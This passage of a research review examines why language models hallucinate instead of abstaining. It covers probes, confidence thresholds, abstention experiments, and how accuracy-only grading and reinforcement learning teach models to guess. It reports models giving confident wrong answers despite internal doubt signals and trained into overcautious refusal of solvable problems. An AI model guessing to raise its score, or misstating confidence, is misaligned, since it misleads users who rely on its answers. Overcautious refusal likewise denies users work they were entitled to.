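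Associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular, as the familiarity account predicts. But unassociated errors, which detectors generally find easier to catch, made up another 34% of answers about the most popular subjects, so they outnumbered associated errors even for famous names.

### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

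Familiarity is a weaker explanation for errors on questions that the model answers correctly in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected trivia questions that a model got right on all six tries. They put a short preamble before each question and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In one preamble, a user asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project, and in the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test.

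The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and the agreement among sampled answers. For each measure, they picked the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the cut-off. The problem was worse in models with chat training. After the school-project preamble, about 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of those from the chat version had a probability of at least 0.9.

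These percentages are shares of the errors on known questions, not of all answers. But the confident errors don't seem to be noise, because the two preambles often produced them on the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on one trivia set, the overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors.

The preamble doesn't change the names in a question, so a change in their familiarity is unlikely to explain the wrong answer. Familiarity can explain why the model doesn't decline, but some other process must lead it to choose the wrong answer over the right one. The stricter definition of knowledge requires consistently right answers, and by that definition "I know this" is even true here, at least without the preamble. It's still a false positive because the user receives a wrong answer. Abstaining would prevent the error, but asking the question without the preamble would help the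 user more.

Part of the effect may come from role-play. In the Alice and Bob preamble, Bob is the weaker student and guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a confident wrong answer could be a confident prediction of what Bob would write. But the errors also occur with the school-project preamble, which gives the model no such role. Role-play can also make a model act as if it doesn't know something it does. In another report in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a model gave the square root of 27 correctly by default, but when the system prompt cast it as a preschool student, its "I don't know" features became more active and it suggested playing with blocks instead.

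Simhi and colleagues set aside cases where a model has learned a wrong answer and gives it with high confidence. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) studies wrong answers that models give with unusually high confidence and finds that they tend to persist even when the model is given counterevidence. An "if you don't know" instruction is unlikely to prevent these answers.

### When the signal is right and the model answers anyway

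In the Karpathy question, the signal itself was wrong. In other cases, the model answers even though its activations contain evidence that it can't.

Brzezinka trained classifiers on the activations of four models to separate real people and places from invented ones, and got AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Three of the models, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, although Qwen3 was wrong about nearly all the real entities. The prompts asked for one sentence on who or what something was and didn't say that "I don't know" was acceptable, so these models might have behaved differently if told it was. The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, did sometimes decline, but its refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities, which Brzezinka attributes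 to a policy of caution about biographies.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did include an instruction. They gave reasoning models math problems with missing or contradictory information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. By the end of the reasoning, classifiers reading the models' activations could tell solvable from unsolvable problems, in most cases with over 80% accuracy. Yet the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable ones. The flaws in these problems are visible in the prompt, so a model doesn't need self-knowledge to detect them. The classifiers may also have picked up on remarks the models had already written in their reasoning, rather than anything hidden.

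*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a wider gap on a medical task. A classifier using a Qwen model's activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, and the paper puts the gap between this internal knowledge and the model's output at 53 percentage points. It appears to get that figure by subtracting the share of hazards the model caught (65 of 144, or 45%) from the AUROC. The two aren't directly comparable, because a model that ranks the cases perfectly can still miss most hazards if its cut-off is too strict. The failed attempts to correct the model's errors are more informative than the 53-point figure. Steering with 3,695 hazard-related features corrected none of them, and a stronger method fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

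Brzezinka proposes that if a model has a usable signal but does not use it, a separate program could read the signal and send the question to a search engine. That would not have helped in the Karpathy case, because the signal indicated that the name was known.

### What a probe can and cannot prove

Most of the evidence for unused signals comes from *linear probes*, the simple classifiers in these experiments. A probe takes the activations $x$ at one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

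$$p(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to examples they have already labelled, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information that predicts the label, but the rest of the model may not use that information. The probe was trained on the correct labels for this exact task, and the model's output may not have been, so we should expect some gap between the two.

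A probe may also succeed by learning something other than the intended label. In Brzezinka's data, a classifier that saw only the spelling of the names separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79. The probes did better, but some of their success may come from how natural a name looks.

To test whether a model uses the signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behavior changes. Che and Li matched questions about known entities with questions about unknown ones and swapped the signal between them, using only values that had occurred on real prompts. They tested the two published features and a broader direction, the average difference between known and unknown entities. The gap in the table is the difference in abstention rate between the two groups of questions, which is 28 percentage points for Gemma and 45 for Llama.

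| Signal | Share of the gap produced by copying "unknown" into known questions | Share of the gap removed by copying "known" into unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Broader direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Broader direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The effects of the two single features are too small to distinguish from zero with this number of questions. The broader direction has a larger effect, which differs between models. In Llama, adding the "unknown" signal to a question about a known entity made the model abstain almost as often as it does for unknown entities, but removing the signal from a question about an unknown entity had little effect. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the network may compensate when the signal is missing at one place. A removal that changes little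 is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the signal. Accurately detecting a signal with a probe is also weak evidence that the model uses it.

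## Telling models to abstain below a stated confidence

An instruction can replace "if you don't know" with a confidence threshold, as in "answer only if you are more than 80% confident". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends this form for tests, together with a matching penalty for wrong answers. The threshold defines what counts as knowing, but the instruction is still a knowledge condition because the model has to estimate its own confidence.

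Researchers can also vary the stated threshold to test whether a model compares its confidence with it. If it does, it should abstain more when the threshold rises and when its confidence falls. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In their account, the model first forms a confidence in its answer, then applies a threshold to it. They studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B. None of these is a current frontier model, and the prompts told all four to reply with a single number and no reasoning.

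### Four phases

The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, and gave each four options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The right option was Michael Sugeno, and the wrong ones were Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it for overconfidence by *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They picked the constant on another 1,000 questions so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. It was 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, whose raw probabilities were far too extreme. The corrected probability is the model's *calibrated confidence*. To measure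 verbal confidence, they showed each model its own answer in a separate request and had it pick one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma's activations. In phase 4, they told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

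The researchers had good reason to measure confidence before the model could abstain. Once the prompt includes a threshold, the probabilities of the four answers already reflect the decision to abstain. In phase 4, GPT-4o's probability for its best answer correlated at −0.91 with abstention, and the effect of the threshold almost disappeared. Anyone relying only on these probabilities would greatly overestimate how much confidence determines the decision.

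### Free abstention

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered therefore rose only to 69.1%. Abstaining cut wrong answers by 63%, but it also cut right answers by 53%. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have cut both by about 57%.

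| Model | Right when forced to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The accuracies on answered questions for Gemma and Qwen follow from the shares in the table. The published figures, 60.5% and 73.1%, don't match those shares.)

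To find out what drove abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. For GPT-4o, the effect of calibrated confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The others were the question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its topic and phrasing. This counts against the idea that GPT-4o had simply learned to decline certain kinds of question. But confidence alone predicted individual decisions only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means the prediction is no better than one based on the overall abstention rate.

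The implied threshold in the table is the confidence at which the fitted formula gives a 50% chance of abstaining. GPT-4o's figure of 77% is uncertain, because the published coefficients for the simplest version of the formula, with confidence as the only predictor, give 56% (2.746/4.871). The chance of abstaining also changes gradually with confidence, so GPT-4o often answered when its confidence was below the threshold and abstained when it was above.

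A bigger problem with reading these thresholds as a model's natural level of caution is that the phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact, every question had one. A model that abstained may therefore have been acting on a false belief about the question rather than on doubt about its own knowledge. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up that used a similar warning, found that GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 72.2% to 34.6% when a neutral prompt left the warning out.

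### Steering Gemma's confidence

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else affects both. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Gemma preferred its answer to abstaining strongly on 25 of them and only slightly on the other 25. The researchers used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering direction.

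On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The steering was small, at most 6% of the size of the activations, so the objection that steering forced the model into an unnatural state applies less to this result than to that of Ferrando and colleagues.

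It's less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, so the low group contained questions on which Gemma had nearly abstained. Pushing Gemma in that direction may change how readily it abstains without changing any estimate of whether it is right.

Kumaran and colleagues address this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect comes through each of several possible routes. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstention option and the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma picks the option with the highest probability, so a measure that includes the abstention option's probability nearly restates the outcome. We should therefore expect it to account for most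 of the effect.

Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered didn't change much. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, it answered about a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the opposite push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Something in Gemma's middle layers clearly controls how often it abstains, but adjusting it is a crude way to filter out errors.

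### The rule behind the instructed thresholds

In phase 4, the researchers told the models to silently rate the probability that their answer was correct, from 0 to 100. The models were to give the answer if the rating was above the threshold and output "5" if it was below. Outputting "5" meant asking an all-knowing model for help, which is a more attractive option than admitting ignorance, so the abstention rates may not apply when models are told to say "I don't know".

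The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\left(\beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_D D\right)$$

where $T$ is the instructed threshold, $C$ is the model's calibrated confidence from phase 1 (both in percent), and $D$ is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right. The probability is one half when the sum is zero. Setting the sum to zero, leaving out $D$ and solving for $T$ gives the *indifference point*, the instructed threshold at which the model abstains half the time. For GPT-4o it is

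$$T_{50} = -\frac{\beta_C}{\beta_T}\,C - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_T} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50} = C$. If it were 80% confident, it would answer at any threshold up to 80% and abstain above that. GPT-4o's indifference point at 80% confidence is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%, so it abstains half the time when told to answer if it is more than 46% confident.

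The first number, 1.80, is the *scale*, which measures how many points the model's indifference point rises for each additional point of confidence. The second, −97.6, is the *shift*, a lean towards answering or abstaining that doesn't depend on confidence. GPT-4o gives its own confidence nearly twice the weight it should, but the shift is so negative that its indifference point always stays below its confidence. Even at 100% confidence, the indifference point is 82%. Below about 54% confidence, it is negative, so GPT-4o abstains more often than not at any threshold, including 0%.

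The switch from answering to abstaining is also gradual. The researchers call its width the policy temperature, $1/\beta_T$, which is 31 points for GPT-4o. The model's chance of abstaining is therefore $\sigma\left((T - T_{50})/31\right)$. For an answer that GPT-4o is 80% confident in, the formula gives a 75% chance of abstaining at a threshold of 80% and a 24% chance at a threshold of 10%.

As Moon notes, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to abstain below 10% confidence. The probabilities of four options add up to 100%, so the most likely option must have a probability of at least 25%. A model that compared that probability with the 10% threshold would never abstain.

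The other models depart from the instruction in different ways.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Indifference point at 80% confidence | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% | 31.0 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% | 16.6 |

Gemma has almost no shift. It is too cautious at 80% confidence because it gives its own confidence too little weight, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's reason. These indifference points leave out $D$, which amounts to setting it to zero, the value for a question that GPT-4o never got right. DeepSeek, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as essentially well calibrated, looks close to ideal on that basis, with an indifference point of 76% at 80% confidence. At average difficulty, by the published coefficients, that point rises to about 96%, which means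 DeepSeek answers too readily. Gemma's rises to about 62% and Qwen's to about 70%. Difficulty made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

All four models therefore respond to the number in the prompt, but none of them applies a stated threshold of 80% accurately. A developer who wants a particular error rate would have to find the right number by testing each model separately.

Smaller models may not respond to the stated threshold at all. In the small open models Moon tested, abstention barely changed with the threshold when a line in the prompt offered abstention as an option. Without that line, abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%. One model made inconsistent decisions on about 40% of the questions, such as declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

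Moon tested whether the comparison was the obstacle by showing the models their own answers, the probability that each was correct, and the threshold. The models then only had to compare two numbers. The 12 main models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without being given the probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

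Moon's models were mostly much smaller than those of Kumaran and colleagues. They also wrote free answers instead of picking an option, and the prompt didn't tell them to rate their confidence first. Any of these could explain the difference. Moon also describes an earlier test in which four frontier models did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, the answers they gave were right less often than the threshold required.

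### A prompt that worked on one model and failed on another

The phase 4 prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at thresholds below 80% and on only about 34% at higher thresholds. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt with the same meaning and answer format. At a threshold of 100%, where a model should abstain on nearly everything, only 13 of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80%.

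The main experiment used the paraphrase that reached 100%, which differs only slightly from the original. "If you are more than T % confident" became "should your confidence be above" the threshold, and "seek the advice of an oracle LLM" became "access an oracle LLM for help". Gemma's knowledge was the same under both prompts, so a confidence signal that could guide abstention was presumably also present with the original wording, but Gemma hardly used it.

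Gemma's scale and shift therefore describe how it behaves with one prompt out of 21, chosen because it produced abstentions. Another paraphrase might have given different values. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of the questions in phase 2, and left it out of the analysis. That makes sense statistically, since there is little to explain when a model almost never abstains. But the finding that confidence guided abstention "in every case" then applies only to models and prompts that produced enough abstentions to study, and doesn't cover models that ignore the instruction.

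### What a model's stated confidence tracks

Verbal confidence predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. Yet in every model it helped predict abstention, even after controlling for calibrated confidence and difficulty. In Gemma, the oddest case, verbal confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53) but predicted free abstention better than calibrated confidence did.

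Kumaran and colleagues explain this by how each measure arises. Calibrated confidence comes from the probabilities that select the answer, so it reflects how strongly the model favours one option. Verbal confidence comes from a second pass, in which the model assesses an answer it has already given. The researchers suggest that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and adding either measure to those activations did not improve predictions of the other.

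In the follow-up, Kumaran had each model answer a question and rate its confidence, then showed it the answer again and asked it to either pass the answer on to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight models and four sets of questions, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

That gap alone doesn't prove much. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below some level, the rating would predict abstention very well, however poorly it tracked correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could account for. If verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance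 (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed the part of calibrated confidence that verbal confidence could account for, the remainder predicted both.

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mostly reflects "commit-readiness", or how prepared the model is to stand by its answer. In Gemma 4 31B, activations recorded right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering along the part of the verbal-confidence direction that didn't overlap with calibrated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

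One objection is that the follow-up includes the model's earlier answer in both the confidence prompt and the abstention prompt, so similar prompts could produce similar replies. But the original study's phase 2 prompt didn't include the earlier answer, and verbal confidence still helped to predict abstention.

The pattern also held in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. Calibrated confidence is a weaker comparison for these models. A reasoning model has often reached its answer before it writes the final token, so that token's probability no longer reflects much uncertainty.

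This matters for stated thresholds because the phase 4 instruction requires the model to make the same self-rating silently. If that rating partly reflects how ready the model already is to commit to an answer, then telling it to commit only when the rating is high is a weaker check than it seems. Even a useful rating doesn't guarantee that the model will abstain when it should. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models mostly fail to abstain more when the penalty for errors rises, even where their ratings would support doing so.

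### A threshold is only as good as the estimate

Kumaran and colleagues' results support the claim that abstention depends on an internal signal, but one that is only loosely related to correctness. Their term for this behavior, "metacognition", can wrongly suggest that the model knows when it is wrong. They looked for a better estimate inside Gemma by training a probe on the activations just before the answer. The probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and its output didn't help to predict abstention beyond the two confidence measures. So Gemma doesn't seem to have left a more accurate signal unused, or at least not one that a linear probe could find at that point.

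The paper gives two AUROCs for GPT-4o's calibrated confidence, 0.90 in the main text and 0.746 in the supplement, so it is unclear how good that confidence was. The lower figure fits better with the small gain in accuracy when GPT-4o could abstain.

Newer models still report high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested frontier models from six labs, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In one test condition, the models gave 167 wrong answers and stated a confidence above 80% for 120 of them. An "abstain below 80%" rule, applied perfectly to those ratings, would have stopped at most 28% of the errors. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

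A developer can have a program, rather than the model, compare the model's confidence with the threshold. Moon did this with the models' P(True) scores for their own answers, after recalibrating the scores on questions with known answers. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the program released answers to 46%, 17% and 4% of the questions, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those answers were right. When the same models decided for themselves, with the line that offered abstention, they answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold.

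The program always applied the rule correctly, but its results depended on the recalibration. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions (TriviaQA) and used it on another (PopQA) with a 75% threshold, it released 29% of the answers, and fewer than 75% of those were right.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, kept the rule fixed and improved the estimate. Qwen3-14B answered trivia questions, and a program released only answers whose estimated chance of being right was above a threshold of 65% or 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, the program released 20.2% of the answers when it used the model's own recalibrated P(True), and 23.0% of those were wrong. When it used an estimate from a separately trained copy of the model, it released 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The trained copy also did better on a second set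 of questions, for which neither estimate had been calibrated. But under a scoring rule that matched the thresholds, it still did worse there than a system that never answered.

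## How rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess

Models often answer when they should abstain, partly because of how developers train and grade them. In the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model gave a different wrong date on each of three tries.

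In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust its behavior, largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the preprint, pretraining produces plausible guesses, and post-training doesn't remove them because most tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues develop this argument and add experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

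The pretraining half of the argument rests on a proof that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when it classifies statements as valid or invalid. Any model that generates statements can also classify them, if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. For birthdays that the model never saw, no pattern separates the true date from the other 364, so the classifier fails and the model must produce errors too. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

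The bound assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, which pretraining encourages. Post-training could reduce errors below the bound by teaching the model to say "I don't know", so the errors that remain after post-training need another explanation.

### When answering pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $p$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

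If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, answering pays only when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For answering to raise the expected score only when a model's confidence is above a threshold $t$, we set $L/(1+L) = t$, so the penalty is $L = t/(1-t)$. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 preprint states the same formula but mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which the Nature version corrects to 3. A model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering with a penalty of 2, although the instruction is to answer only above 75%, and would lose 0.2 with a penalty of 3.

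| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The effect of an "if you don't know" instruction on a model's score depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The invented model from the first section got 600 questions right and 400 wrong without the instruction, and 570 right and 240 wrong with it. If only correct answers count, the instruction lowers the score from 600 to 570. If each wrong answer loses a point, it raises the score from 200 to 330. If each wrong answer loses three points, it raises the score from −600 to −150, but the model would do better to abstain on every question.

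### Two OpenAI models on the same test

OpenAI published the blog post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with the preprint in September 2025. The post compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions that Kumaran and colleagues also used.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. With a one-point penalty for each error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini would score −51.

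Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the Nature paper. The model they call GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When they added a line to the prompt saying that errors carried no penalty and that the model should always make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

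The second run also shows how well GPT-5-mini had chosen which questions to decline. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the newly answered questions, compared with 43% of those it had originally chosen to answer. It had therefore tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right, which measuring accuracy alone doesn't reward.

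The two models differ in many ways besides how they handle doubt, so the comparison illustrates the incentive but doesn't show that it caused o4-mini's guessing. The blog post says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose training data, methods and model versions partly by test scores. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions could lead that model to score an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

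### Training on correctness alone

Using the same kind of score as a training reward gives more direct evidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".

Before training and without access to retrieved documents, the model got 40.1% of the test questions right and 44.5% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 15%. Afterwards it got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, and never abstained. Training replaced the abstentions with about 3 percentage points of right answers and 13 of wrong ones.

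The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all of them receive −1 and training changes nothing. If the group also contains a right answer, the abstentions fall below the average and become less likely. Training can therefore make abstentions less likely but never more likely, even on questions where abstaining is the best available reply.

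### Objections to the incentive argument

Error penalties are an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues point to exams that have long used them. They add to this idea by proposing that a test state its penalty next to the question, and that developers change the main benchmarks instead of creating more specialized ones. If most scoreboards reward guessing, a separate hallucination test has little influence on which model a company releases.

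A more basic objection is that hallucinations are inevitable, so no change in scoring can help. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use, so the reply shows little more than that avoiding hallucinations is possible. The opposite objection is that better models and web search will remove the problem without new scoring. Kalai and colleagues reply that some questions have no findable answer. When a search fails, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

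They have some experimental support for their claim that scoring affects which techniques developers adopt. They had four frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the technique. When the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers, the technique improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

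Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and differences in how much harm errors do.

The experiment also shows that telling models the penalty for an error is not always enough to stop them from answering too often. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

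### A changed policy or a damaged signal

Training can produce false positives by changing the model's *policy*, so that it answers even when its confidence is low. It can also damage the confidence *signal*, so that the model becomes surer without being right more often, or its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. If only the policy has changed, a developer can still use a confidence threshold to decide when the model should abstain, but no threshold will help if the signal has lost that separation.

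The model Wei and colleagues trained with the correctness-only reward stopped abstaining, which shows that its policy changed but not whether the signal survived. GPT-5-mini's policy also changed between its two runs on SimpleQA, without any training, because only the prompt differed.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found evidence of damage in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which come with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. When they then asked the model to state its confidence, its AUROC was 0.50, and its expected calibration error and *Brier score* were both 0.37. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with 63% accuracy that stated 100%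 confidence in every answer would get the same three figures.

The pattern was the same on six datasets the model had not trained on. Accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but the model became more confident, and the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Its stated confidence had barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before training, with an AUROC of 0.54, so it had little of that ability to lose. The probabilities of the trained model's answer tokens still had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so they contained information about correctness that its stated confidence no longer conveyed.

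Damani and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. The grader may contribute to this overconfidence. In much post-training, a model that imitates human preferences sets the reward without checking the response against a known answer. If that grader gives confident wording higher scores, training will reward such wording whether or not the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues point out a related weakness, that language models used to grade answers sometimes accept long, wrong solutions to math problems.

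*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) contains the fullest comparison of signals before and after training. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for accuracy on three sets of factual questions, and accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every case. They then measured how well four signals separated right answers from wrong ones: the average log-probability of the answer, P(True), the agreement among sampled answers, and a linear probe.

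The first three signals often lost much of their AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B, but most changes were small in the two Qwen models. The probe held up much better in all three models, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. The activations still contained the information, but the usual ways of reading it had become less reliable.

That finding may not generalize. Damani and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to their accuracy-trained model, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.55 on HotpotQA. The two studies used different models, questions and probing positions, so it is unclear which difference matters.

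### Teaching models to say "I don't know"

The early remedy was to fine-tune a model on examples of admitting ignorance. Researchers first test which training questions the model can answer, then write target replies that match the results. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning, described in the first section, works this way, as does R-Tuning, a widely used method from 2024. In Wei and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, the model answers each question 256 times, and if it is never right, the target reply is "I don't know."

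These labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what the model can do. The model can also learn to be cautious in general instead of learning which questions it can answer. When Wei and colleagues gave their R-Tuning model grade-school math problems, it abstained on 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The original model had solved 83%.

### Rewards for abstaining

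Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because the grader scores whatever the model currently says. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the scoring rule above with a penalty of 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions now score above the group's average, so training makes them more likely.

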